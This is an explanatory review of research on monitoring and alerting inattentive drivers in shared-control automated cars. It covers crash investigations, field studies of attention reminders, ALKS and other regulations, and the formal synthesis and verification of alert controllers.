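# Radu Calinescu on keeping drivers attentive in shared-control autonomous driving

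## The problem of the inattentive driver, and the evidence from the road

In shared-control driving, an automated system and a human take turns driving a car or divide the work between them. This relies on a person who may have to take over at short notice after many minutes with little to do. In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) proposed a system to keep that person ready. Sensors track the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating, along with data from the car. A neural network uses these to predict whether, how fast and how well the driver would take over, and the system then classes the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. Software called a controller decides how to react, choosing visual, acoustic or vibrating alerts and slowing the car if needed. The researchers computed this controller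 from a probabilistic model instead of writing it by hand, and they presented the system as work in progress.

Radu Calinescu is a professor of computer science at the University of York. According to his home page, *Radu Calinescu*, his team develops theory and tools for making autonomous systems "verifiably safe". Much of that work is formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a stated requirement. The 2021 paper came out of Safe-SCAD, short for "safety of shared control in autonomous driving". Lu Feng of the University of Virginia led the project, with Corina Pasareanu of Carnegie Mellon University and Calinescu as co-investigators. The Lloyd's Register Foundation funded it through its Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and Calinescu's project list, *Research*, dates it to 2019–2021. The project's question, according to the University of York's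 *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, was how to measure a safety driver's awareness of the situation while the car is in control, so that the car can hand control back safely.

### What the car asks of the driver

The standard scale of driving automation, J3016, runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and notice hazards unprompted. At Level 3 the driver may stop supervising, but must take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car may also request a takeover, for instance when it nears a road outside its design limits, but it can handle the situation if the driver doesn't respond. Calinescu and colleagues expect inattention to cause possibly fatal accidents at Levels 2 and 3, and frequent emergency stops at Level 4.

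Their worked example is the Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), a system for motorway driving. In June 2020 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for ALKS, which Highways News described as the first binding international regulation for a Level 3 vehicle. Under the 2020 rule, a drive with ALKS goes roughly as follows.

The driver sits in the driving seat with the belt fastened. All the system's components work, the weather is within its limits, and the road bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical separation. Once the driver switches the system on, it keeps the car in its lane, adapts the speed to the traffic between 0 and 60 km/h, and can stop to avoid a collision. While it is on, the system must keep judging whether the driver is available. The regulation suggests blinking, eye closure and conscious head or body movements as signs, but lets manufacturers choose their own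 method.

When the car approaches a stretch of road it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". According to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), any on-board display the driver has been using for other activities must shut off at that moment. An attentive driver takes the wheel, and the car may slow down to give the driver more time to do so. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. The car must also issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat or ignores alerts to pay attention.

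The British government's 2020 consultation on ALKS proposed giving an inattentive driver 15 seconds to respond. Calinescu and colleagues built that kind of limit into their definition of "inattentive", under which the car will have to perform the manoeuvre unless the driver recovers in time. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, cite experiments in which takeover took from about 2 to more than 40 seconds, depending on the scenario and the driver's state. Some drivers who intend to respond could therefore miss a 15-second limit.

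The manoeuvre is a last resort because it can leave the car stopped in a motorway lane with traffic approaching from behind. The 2021 paper therefore includes a middle class of semi-attentive drivers, whose condition does not yet require a stop and for whom an alert may prevent one. For the same reason, the three researchers expect a fairly modest benefit for ALKS. They assume the car can keep itself safe by stopping if necessary, and they hope for fewer stops and better progress with the journey.

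### Crash investigations

The paper's premise is that people find it extremely difficult to stay attentive while overseeing automation. The three works that Calinescu and colleagues cite for this general claim all concern fatigue, which is only part of the problem, since a well-rested driver can also lose attention. For cars, they cite a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, another in California in 2018, and a review of accidents in California involving autonomous cars that professional safety drivers were testing.

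In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the US National Transportation Safety Board describes a 2018 crash in Mountain View. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, steered out of its lane into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, did nothing to prevent the crash. The investigators attributed this to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a game on his phone. They also listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing cause.

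Eight years later the same agency was investigating much the same failure in cars with better sensors. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in early 2024. Both were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera watches their gaze. Both hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. All three people who died were drivers of the stationary vehicles, which also illustrates the danger of having an automated car stop in a live lane.

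Investigators of the San Antonio crash used the camera's data to reconstruct where the driver looked in the five seconds before impact. He looked at the infotainment screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Each glance at the road reset the countdown to the next alert, so the monitor classed him as attentive although he had spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. He had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

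The Philadelphia crash exposed a different gap in driver monitoring, because the system recorded the driver as facing the windshield when she was probably using a phone. Investigators put a volunteer in the same model of car and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking at the windshield. The driver in the crash was also impaired and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so inattention was one cause among several.

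The NTSB draws on more direct research than the 2021 paper does, citing decades of studies from several industries that found people poorly suited to monitoring automation. It adds that all of its earlier Level 2 investigations had found inattention or distraction arising from overreliance. Such investigations can show in detail how attention fails, but because they start from a crash, they cannot show how often it fails among the many drivers who do not crash.

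### Do attention reminders work?

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recorded ordinary driving by 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and drove it as their own. Together they covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The car checked for attention through a steering-wheel sensor that measured turning force. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed an icon and a flashing light, then added tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

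The drivers triggered 3,858 of these reminders, and 98% went no further than the first, silent stage. Per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, the estimated rate of first-stage reminders rose from 262 in week one to 331 in week four, while the rate of escalated ones fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long the car would wait, and they answered sooner, then took their hands off again sooner. In the period around a first-stage reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving.

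Whether this counts as gaming the system depends partly on the definition, since some reminders were not deserved. In 52% of the first-stage cases that the researchers could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor. But drivers also silenced 126 reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another body part. The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. It also had no comparison group without reminders. Alexandra Mueller, the lead author, concluded in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards must ensure that the change amounts to more attentive driving. That seems right, since the study shows that drivers respond to reminders but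 gives little reason to think that their attention returns when they do.

This matters for the 2021 proposal because its controller depends on estimates of how drivers react to alerts, and in this study those reactions changed within four weeks.

A second field trial did compare assisted with manual driving. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 people in Volvo S90 cars for four weeks. In the second fortnight, drivers using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, had higher odds of visual-manual distraction (eating, grooming, handling a phone) or of driving with both hands off the wheel than when they drove unassisted. For two of the three groups, the odds had also risen since the first fortnight. For the third group, they were high from the start and stayed high. IIHS reports that this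 group was distracted more than 30% of the time, even though its cars had updated attention reminders. The researchers had also recruited this group differently, choosing people who did a lot of motorway driving, so the result does not prove that the update was useless.

Pnina Gershon of MIT, who worked on both trials, calls this habit "check behaviors", meaning glances or touches just long enough to satisfy the monitor. She describes them for both camera systems and steering-wheel sensors in MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). The San Antonio driver's glances also satisfied the monitor, whether or not he meant them to.

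British evidence is more limited. For *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) at the University of Leeds reviewed the literature for the UK transport department and interviewed suppliers of monitoring systems. They found more inattention with Level 2 assistance than in manual driving, and still more when drivers may take their hands off the wheel. They doubted that current monitors detect inattention reliably. They were also unsure how far the hands-off findings apply to Britain, because the systems were then on sale only in North America, where drivers are much more likely than British drivers to do other things at the wheel.

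Some evidence suggests that automation does not always distract drivers. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* describes an experiment in which Level 2 automation raised drivers' workload. The researchers suggest that drivers may have paid more attention to their surroundings than in manual driving. However, a higher workload is only indirect evidence of attention to the road, and drivers may well behave better in an experiment than after weeks of commuting with the system. Design may also matter. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, those whose systems tolerate some manual steering were 40–48% less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in unnerving situations. The survey relied on owners' predictions of their own behavior and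 did not observe their driving.

All of these field studies concern Level 2, while the 2021 paper starts from ALKS, where the driver is allowed to look away. The studies support the premise that people fill the time that automation frees, and that they adapt to whatever the car measures. They provide much less evidence about how well someone absorbed in a film responds to a takeover request. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 739 takeovers by 16 drivers, reports that even at Level 2 drivers start far more takeovers than cars do. Drivers who choose when to take over have usually already seen a reason to do so.

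### The rules in 2026

The ALKS regulation, UN Regulation No. 157, has changed a good deal since Calinescu and colleagues wrote. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. An early amendment extended it to lorries, buses and coaches and, as Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* reported, required them to have a system that recognises whether the driver is available. The larger change came in June 2022, when the UN forum raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimum-risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). These amendments entered into force on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*.

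The higher speed makes the attentiveness problem harder. In 15 seconds a car travels 250 metres at 60 km/h and about 540 metres at 130 km/h, unless it slows down. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the same forum adopted a broader framework for these systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and monitoring after deployment.

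The European Union's General Safety Regulation, (EU) 2019/2144, addresses distraction in all cars, whatever their level of automation. It defines an advanced driver distraction warning as a system that helps the driver keep paying attention to the traffic and "warns the driver when he or she is distracted". Since July 2026 every new car sold in the EU must have one, according to Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*. The United States has no equivalent. The NTSB has called for national performance requirements for driver monitoring, citing as an example the European consumer rating scheme Euro NCAP, which gives its top safety ratings only to cars whose monitors detect repeated short glances away from the road. Ford's monitor in San Antonio did not detect such glances.

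China has gone furthest on Level 3. On 4 August 2026 its industry ministry published GB 44721-2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* ("Level 3 automated driving systems must have driver takeover monitoring") that an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and that a Level 3 system must monitor the driver's ability to take over. This monitoring requirement is closer than the EU's warning to what Safe-SCAD set out to predict, because a driver can be looking at the road and still be unfit to take over.

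## The 2021 model and the controllers computed from it

The system that Calinescu and colleagues proposed predicts whether a driver is fit to take over and decides how the car should respond. Most of their paper concerns that decision.

### From sensor readings to alerts

The system repeats four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), a common pattern for software that adjusts itself while it runs. For monitoring, the Safe-SCAD team used eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, and the car supplies readings such as its steering angle and lane position.

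The analysis stage turns the predictions of the project's neural network, DeepTake, into an attentiveness level. If DeepTake predicts no response to a takeover request, the system classes the driver as inattentive. Otherwise the level depends on the predicted time and quality of the takeover, and on the car's speed. The researchers also planned to lower the level when the sensor readings fell in a range where they had not shown DeepTake's predictions to be robust.

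"Attentive" therefore means here that the driver could respond to a takeover request in time, even at the highest speed the system allows. A driver reading a message might count as attentive when one staring blankly at the road does not. Ford's monitor in the San Antonio crash measured attention by where the driver looked. The 2021 definition is closer to what matters for safety, but it is harder to check because it involves a prediction that only an actual takeover can test.

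The controller does the planning. It acts only when the driver's attentiveness level changes or when a timer expires, and the timer runs only while the driver is less than fully attentive. For example, if the driver becomes semi-attentive while no alerts are on, the controller looks up its rule for that situation, which might turn on a sound. If the driver is still semi-attentive when the timer expires, the controller looks up its rule for a semi-attentive driver with the sound already on, which might add a vibration and a lower speed. The execution stage puts these choices into effect.

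Once the driver is attentive again, the controller always switches off every alert and returns the car to normal speed. The researchers set that rule in advance and had a computer work out all the others.

### The formal problem

The model represents the situation at any moment by the driver's attentiveness level, which alerts are on, and the speed level. The paper's main example has three attentiveness levels, two alerts and two speed levels.

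The researchers then define measures of nuisance, progress and risk. Nuisance depends on which alerts are on, and is zero when none are. Progress depends on the speed, and could be the distance covered in an hour. Risk depends on both the speed and the driver's attentiveness level. The problem is to choose alerts and speeds that keep nuisance and risk low and progress high over a drive of a given length.

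These aims conflict because alerts annoy the driver and slowing down delays the journey. The researchers therefore look for Pareto-optimal controllers. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other controller dominates it. The results of all such controllers make up the Pareto front.

With this approach, nobody has to decide how much annoyance a given reduction in risk is worth until they pick a controller from the Pareto front. Somebody must also supply the scores within each measure, such as how much riskier an inattentive driver is at normal speed than at reduced speed.

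### A model made of random moves

The researchers calculate the three totals for a given controller by modelling the driver, the car and the controller together as a continuous-time Markov chain. Such a chain is a set of states with random moves between them, in which the next move depends only on the present state. Their example has 48 states, which come from three attentiveness levels, four combinations of alerts, two speeds, and whether or not the controller is active.

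Each possible move has a rate, equal to one divided by the average time until the move happens if no other move happens first. If the controller needs 500 milliseconds on average to act, its rate is 2 per second. If the rates of all the moves out of a state add up to r, the probability of leaving that state within time t is 1 − e^(−rt). The probability that a particular move happens first is proportional to its rate. Suppose a semi-attentive driver recovers at a rate of 3 per minute and deteriorates at a rate of 1 per minute. The total rate is 4 per minute, so the driver stays semi-attentive for 15 seconds on average and then recovers with probability 3/4.

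The model uses the same formula for the timer. A real timer set to 10 seconds expires after 10 seconds, but the modelled delay is random. It is shorter than one second about 10% of the time and longer than 20 seconds about 14% of the time. This simplification probably has little effect on totals over several hours.

The researchers attach three "rewards" to each state. In this field, a reward is any quantity that builds up over time, even an unwelcome one. For instance, nuisance accumulates while an alert is on, at the rate set for that alert. They want the expected cumulative reward, which is the average total for a whole drive over many repetitions of the same drive.

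Probabilistic model checking computes such averages. As Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, the software usually builds the full model from a compact description, simplifies it, and solves the resulting equations. It does not simulate individual drives, so the answer has no sampling error.

### An invented example

A much smaller model, with invented figures, illustrates this kind of calculation. The driver is either attentive or inattentive, and an attentive driver lapses after 10 minutes on average. Recovery takes an average of 2 minutes without an alert and 10 seconds with one. The controller reacts instantly.

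Without alerts, the driver is inattentive for 2 minutes in every 12, or about 40 minutes in a 4-hour drive. With alerts, the driver is inattentive for 10 seconds in every 10 minutes and 10 seconds, or about 4 minutes over the same drive. This reduction requires about 4 minutes of alerts.

| Controller (invented figures, 4-hour drive) | Minutes inattentive | Minutes of alerts | Number of lapses | Lapses longer than 15 seconds |
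|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 40 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Alert during each lapse | 4 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| Alert always on | 4 | 240 | 24 | 5 |

The first two controllers are Pareto-optimal among these three, since the first causes no nuisance and the second allows much less inattention. The third is not, because it causes far more nuisance than the second and is no better at ending lapses. Alerts slightly raise the number of lapses, because a driver who spends more time attentive has more chances to lapse.

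### Searching 280 trillion controllers

The 2021 example has too many possible controllers to list them all like this. Two alerts and two speeds give the controller 8 settings to choose from. It needs a rule for each combination of the 8 current settings and the two lower attentiveness levels, which makes 16 rules with 8 options each. That gives 8^16 candidate controllers, or about 280 trillion. Some behave identically because they differ only in rules for settings they never reach, but too many remain to check one by one.

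Alasmari's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Model Checking Techniques for the Verification and Synthesis of Software Systems* (2021), covers the same controller. It reports that the leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm, could find Pareto-optimal solutions for certain pairs of aims but not for three, and could not synthesise controllers from continuous-time models of this type. The thesis may overstate these limits, since *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists support for several aims at once in a closely related kind of continuous-time model.

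The researchers used EvoChecker, a tool that pairs a model checker with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and random variation. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Tamburrelli (2018), in *Synthesis of probabilistic models for quality-of-service software engineering*, describe how it works. Applied to the driver problem, the steps are:

1. EvoChecker represents each controller as a string of "genes", here 16 numbers from 0 to 7, and creates a random starting population.
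2. It inserts each controller's rules into the model, which gives an ordinary Markov chain. The model checker then calculates that controller's nuisance, progress and risk.
3. It ranks the controllers by whether others dominate them. It also favours those whose results have few close neighbours, so that the final set covers a wide range of trade-offs.
4. It mixes the genes of good controllers, changes some at random, keeps the best of the old population, and returns to step 2.

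When the search stops, EvoChecker returns the controllers that no other member of the final population dominates.

For a 4-hour drive, the search took 98.58 seconds on a Mac mini, using the Storm model checker. It produced a Pareto front of controllers, each with its calculated nuisance, progress and risk. Calinescu and colleagues plot this front but do not discuss individual controllers or compare them with a simple hand-written rule. Their result shows that the method can generate a range of trade-offs quickly, but not how much better those controllers are than what an engineer would have designed without it.

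The paper reports that the search used a population of 7,000 and 1,000 iterations. Even if that means seven million evaluations, the search examined at most one candidate in 40 million. But each evaluation would then have taken about 14 millionths of a second, whereas Gerasimou and colleagues needed between 0.09 and 0.42 seconds per evaluation on other models, so the true number of evaluations was probably much smaller.

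### What "verified" covers

Calinescu and colleagues describe the controllers as formally verified. This means that the model checker has calculated each controller's three totals from the model, and that those values are exact apart from small errors that arise because computers round numbers like 0.1. Hensel and colleagues note that some standard algorithms stop without guaranteeing the requested precision, although Storm also offers methods that do guarantee it. This is a minor concern for a model of 48 states.

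A "verified" controller can still have an unacceptably high risk, because the 2021 problem sets no limits. EvoChecker can enforce limits, such as a success rate of at least 98%, but here it only searches for trade-offs between the three measures. If every alert causes some nuisance and slowing down reduces progress, a controller that does nothing is Pareto-optimal, because no other controller can match it on both nuisance and progress. It could still be the most dangerous controller on the Pareto front.

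The front is approximate. Gerasimou and colleagues tested EvoChecker on a currency-trading system and a power-management system, and it clearly outperformed random search on both. They could not compute the true Pareto fronts, so they compared each result with the best solutions from all their runs combined. This is good evidence that the search works well, but it does not show how close the results are to the optimum. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025), D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues present a newer method that uses sampling to put a statistical confidence band around the true front. However, the method is only guaranteed to produce this band in the long run, and with a limited budget it too relies on heuristics.

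Another limitation is that all three totals are averages. In the invented example, alerts cut inattention to 4 minutes, yet about 5 of the 24 lapses still last longer than 15 seconds, the response time that the British government proposed for ALKS. Model checkers can calculate the probability of such events, but the 2021 search did not use any of these probabilities as an objective. The model also has no state for a car that has stopped because its driver did not respond. The paper defines a risk for that manoeuvre, but in Alasmari's more detailed formulas risk depends only on attentiveness and speed, and a stop adds nothing to it. The omission is significant because the main benefit the researchers expected for ALKS was fewer such stops.

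The model's most serious weakness is that engineers have to estimate how long drivers take to lapse and recover under each combination of alerts and speed, whereas they can measure how fast the controller's code runs. Calinescu and colleagues suggest taking the driver figures from published studies, experiments or recordings of real drives, but they say the experiments they reviewed had little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. If the driver in the invented example lapses after 5 minutes instead of 10, inattention with alerts doubles to about 8 minutes. The model checker would calculate either figure correctly, but its results wouldn't show which was true of real drivers. The model also assumes that DeepTake classifies the driver correctly, an assumption that the team's later work dropped.

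Even with perfect averages, the model could not represent a driver's growing fatigue over four hours. The next state depends only on the present one, so an attentive driver is as likely to lapse in the next minute at the start of the drive as at the end. In the invented example, that probability is always about 10%.

The model cannot represent habituation either. Its state records which alerts are on now but not earlier ones, so the controller can escalate during a single lapse, but the model treats the fiftieth alert as being as effective as the first. Mueller and colleagues found that the Tesla drivers they studied changed how they responded to reminders within four weeks. If habituation lengthened recovery in the invented example from 10 seconds to 30, inattention would rise from 4 minutes to about 11.

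### Planned remedies

Calinescu and colleagues planned several improvements that address these weaknesses. One is to personalise the controller. A recorder in the car, like those some insurers fit for new drivers, would supply rates for an individual driver, and the system would compute a new controller when those rates changed significantly. This could deal with habituation over weeks. A search of under two minutes would be fast enough, but collecting the data would take much longer. A driver who lapses every 10 minutes provides only about two dozen examples in four hours, and the model needs rates for eight combinations of alerts and speed.

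The researchers also intended to refine the Markov chain using observed timings. They could, for example, split "attentive" into a fresh state and a tired one, so that lapses became more likely as the drive went on. Each additional state would mean more rates to estimate.

The researchers wanted to test the search with more alerts and speeds. Three of each would raise the number of candidates to about 10^66, which is within the range that Gerasimou and colleagues had tried on other systems. The researchers also considered controllers that choose between actions at random with set probabilities, which Alasmari says can perform better in many situations.

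Robust synthesis may be the most useful of these ideas while driver data remain scarce, because it looks for controllers that still perform well when drivers differ from the estimates. Current tools can help. Volk and colleagues show that Storm accepts models in which an uncertain probability is a range instead of a single number. Suppose we know only that the driver in the invented example lapses every 5 to 20 minutes on average. Over four hours, the driver is then inattentive for between 22 and 69 minutes without alerts, and between 2 and 8 minutes with them. The controller with alerts leaves less inattention across the whole range of lapse rates, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that an alert restores attention in 10 seconds.

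## Tests on recorded data and in a driving simulator

The 2021 controller can only be as good as the predictions it receives from DeepTake. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained the DeepTake network on data from a driving simulator. Participants read, used a phone or did something else while the car drove itself, and then received takeover requests.

Each data point included readings from the driver's body and from the car, such as pedal positions and the distance to any hazard. It also included the driver's current activity, gender, and measures of perceived workload and stress. The workload and stress measures would be hard to obtain on the road without asking the driver.

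DeepTake was 96% accurate in predicting whether drivers would take over, 93% in predicting how quickly and 83% in predicting how well. These overall figures do not distinguish between overlooking a driver who is unfit to take over and bothering one who is fit, although the two errors have very different consequences.

More recent work has not settled on a general rule that could replace such predictions. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which the right moment for a takeover request varied with the driver, what else the driver was doing, and the surroundings. Mostafavi and colleagues cite 2025 research that found fixed time budgets insufficient.

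### When the prediction is wrong

In the 2021 paper, the researchers argued that DeepTake's errors were tolerable because the car can always stop itself. Even for ALKS, that argument is weaker than it looks, because each driver the system misses may lead to one of the risky stops it was meant to prevent. The argument fails at Level 2, where the driver is the fallback.

One response is to verify the network. According to the University of York, the Safe-SCAD team used formal analysis to quantify the uncertainty of the project's network. Such analysis can show, for instance, that a small change in the sensor readings would not change a prediction, but it cannot show that the prediction is correct or that a car relying on it keeps risk below a given limit.

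### Building the errors into the model

DeepDECS, short for "deep-learning aware discrete-event controller synthesis", accepts that the network makes errors and computes a controller that allows for them. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues applied it to collision avoidance for a mobile robot and to driver inattention.

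The method first sorts the network's predictions by how trustworthy they are, using checks fast enough to run in the car. The researchers used two checks, which sort the predictions into four groups according to which checks they pass. The confidence check passes a prediction if the network gives its chosen class a probability of at least 0.8, after an adjustment that brings the network's probabilities closer to its real accuracy. The robustness check passes a prediction if no change to the input smaller than a set distance would change the prediction.

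Next, the researchers run the network on test data for which they know the right answers, and count its errors in each group. Let k be the true class, k′ the predicted class and v the results of the checks. The probability they need is

p(k′, v | k) = (class-k test cases predicted as k′ with check results v) ÷ (all class-k test cases).

The robot provides a worked example with real counts. The test data held 43,379 cases in which the robot was not on a collision course. With the confidence check alone, they divide as follows:

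| Robot not on a collision course | Passed the confidence check | Failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 25,095 (58%) | 8,571 (20%) |
| Network wrong | 1,266 (3%) | 8,447 (19%) |

The network is right in 78% of these cases overall, but in 95% of those that passed the check and only 50% of those that failed it. A controller that receives the result of the check can act on a confirmed prediction and treat an unconfirmed one with caution.

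The third step puts these probabilities into a discrete-time Markov chain, whereas the 2021 model used continuous time. Engineers first write a model that assumes perfect perception, and a software tool then adds the errors. Each round of the resulting model has three stages for the driver: the alerts take effect, the driver's true attentiveness level changes or stays the same, and the network produces an estimate, which may be wrong, along with the results of the checks. The controller then chooses the alerts for the next round. Risk accumulates according to the driver's true level, but the controller's rules can use only the estimate and the results of the checks.

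Finally, a search looks for the controllers with the best trade-offs, as in 2021, but now only among those that satisfy stated limits.

Calinescu and colleagues also prove that whatever a controller can achieve with an imperfect network, some controller with perfect perception could achieve too. So if even perfect perception cannot satisfy the limits, engineers can stop looking for a better network and change something else, such as the alerts. The researchers also prove that adding another check can never make the best available controllers worse, even if the check is usually wrong, because the error counts would show the pattern. They compare such a check to a weather forecast that reliably predicts sunshine on rainy days. Its regular users would learn to take an umbrella when it predicted sun.

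These proofs assume the measured probabilities are correct, but each check divides the test data into smaller groups, which makes the error rates less certain. For example, if the network misjudged 10 of 100 inattentive drivers, DeepDECS would use an error rate of 10%, though the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 5% and 18%.

The model also assumes that errors are independent of each other. If, to use an invented figure, the network failed to detect a driver's inattention in 20% of checks, the model would put the chance of five such failures in a row at about 0.03%. But if the errors have a lasting cause, such as an unusual heart rate or glasses that interfere with the eye tracker, the network might miss that driver's inattention for the whole trip. The average error rate can be the same whether the network occasionally misjudges many drivers or constantly misjudges a few.

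### The driver case study

The team dropped speed control from the 2021 driver problem, so the controller now only chooses among the eight combinations of a visual, an acoustic and a vibrating alert. They shortened the drive from four hours to 45 minutes. They also made alerts more annoying to attentive drivers than to inattentive ones, which is more realistic and gives the controller a reason to avoid false alarms.

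The search now also decides whether to switch off the alerts when the network classes a driver as attentive. In 2021, this was a fixed rule. Including the decision in the search makes sense when the classification may be wrong, because an alert could be worth the annoyance if an "attentive" classification has failed both checks.

The 2024 controller seems to have lost the 2021 version's ability to escalate alerts during a single lapse. As the 2024 paper describes them, its rules depend on the predicted level and the checks, but not on which alerts are already on.

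The system checks the driver every 4 seconds, or 675 times in a 45-minute drive. Each check adds 0 to the risk total if the driver is attentive, 1 if semi-attentive and 4 if inattentive. The researchers limited the expected total to 100. On average, this allows at most 25 inattentive checks (100 seconds) if the driver is never semi-attentive, or 100 semi-attentive checks (6 minutes and 40 seconds) if the driver is never inattentive. They also capped expected nuisance at 6,000, or about 9 per check.

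As in 2021, these totals are averages, so an individual drive can exceed 100. Even with an average of 100, up to half of all drives could total 200 or more. The weights are also a judgement. It is plausible that an inattentive check is four times as bad as a semi-attentive one, but the researchers do not derive that ratio from crash data, and a total of 100 does not correspond to any known probability of an accident.

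The probabilities that drivers lose and regain attention matter even more. The researchers' account of the case study explains how they measured the network's errors, but gives no source for how often drivers lose attention or how well each alert restores it. DeepDECS therefore replaces the 2021 model's assumption of perfect classification with a measurement, but keeps its assumptions about human behaviour.

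### What the calculations showed

The team trained a network with DeepTake's design to sort drivers into the three attentiveness levels. The University of York's *combined verification* describes this network as predicting the driver's response time, so the controller seems to depend mainly on that one of DeepTake's three outputs. The team used 60% of the simulator data for training, 15% for calibration and validation, and 25% to measure errors.

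Calinescu and his colleagues computed controllers for four arrangements: no runtime checks, the confidence check, the robustness check, and both. For comparison, they added a hypothetical network that is never wrong. Predictions that passed the checks were much more likely to be correct. Slightly under half of the test data passed the robustness check, while in the arrangements that included the confidence check, well over half passed at least one check.

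The confidence check brought the available trade-offs between risk and nuisance much closer to those of the perfect network. The robustness check helped far less, and using both checks gave almost the same results as using the confidence check alone.

This is useful because the two checks differ greatly in computing time. On an ordinary laptop, the confidence check took as little as 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, while both checks together took up to 110.2 milliseconds. Even the slower figure is fast enough, at under 3% of the 4 seconds between checks. The researchers compare it with the 30 seconds within which, by their reading, the UN regulation requires a car to establish that its driver is unavailable. But if the car has limited computing power, an engineer would lose little by leaving out the robustness check.

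The researchers also computed controllers as if the network were always right. Under that false assumption, none of the controllers was expected to meet both limits, and their actual results differed from the expected ones once the team allowed for the network's errors. The comparison is therefore more convincing as evidence that ignoring errors makes the calculations unreliable than as a measure of how much more dangerous the resulting car would be.

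The search ran for five hours on five processors of a university computing cluster. The team set that duration in advance, so a shorter run might have done as well. According to the paper, the arrangement without checks has only three rules with eight options each, which gives 512 possible controllers, few enough to try them all. With both checks, there are 12 rules and about 69 billion possible controllers. The researchers consider five hours acceptable because manufacturers would compute the controller only once, during development. A search that long would be less convenient under the 2021 plan, which was to compute a new controller whenever an individual driver's habits changed.

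All of these results were calculated from a model. The error rates it uses came from recordings of real people in a simulator, but no driver received an alert from these controllers during the evaluation.

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees also hold only if the test data represent the conditions the car will meet. Otherwise, the controllers may perform worse than calculated or break the limits. The researchers give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and then used in snow. They suggest monitoring for such changes and repeating the whole process with new data when one occurs.

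The driver test data clearly do not meet that condition, because they come from the same simulator study as the training data. The researchers describe how they split the data, but not whether they also split the people. If recordings of the same person ended up in both parts, the error rates measure how well the network works for drivers in its training data, whereas a car buyer would be new to it. People in a simulator also know that they cannot be hurt, which may affect how far their attention drifts and what can be inferred from their heart rate.

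### The demonstrator study

The Safe-SCAD team also built a demonstrator and tested it on people in a driving simulator. Drivers reacted to takeover requests in 0.695 seconds on average when the system issued alerts, compared with 0.88 seconds in the comparison condition. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in the 0.185 seconds saved. Both times are far shorter than the 2 to more than 40 seconds that Mostafavi and colleagues cite for takeovers, so they are probably times to a first reaction, not to a completed takeover.

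The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (t(46) = −1.77, p = 0.081). If the system made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 0.40 seconds faster with the system to 0.03 seconds slower, so the result is compatible with either a useful improvement or none.

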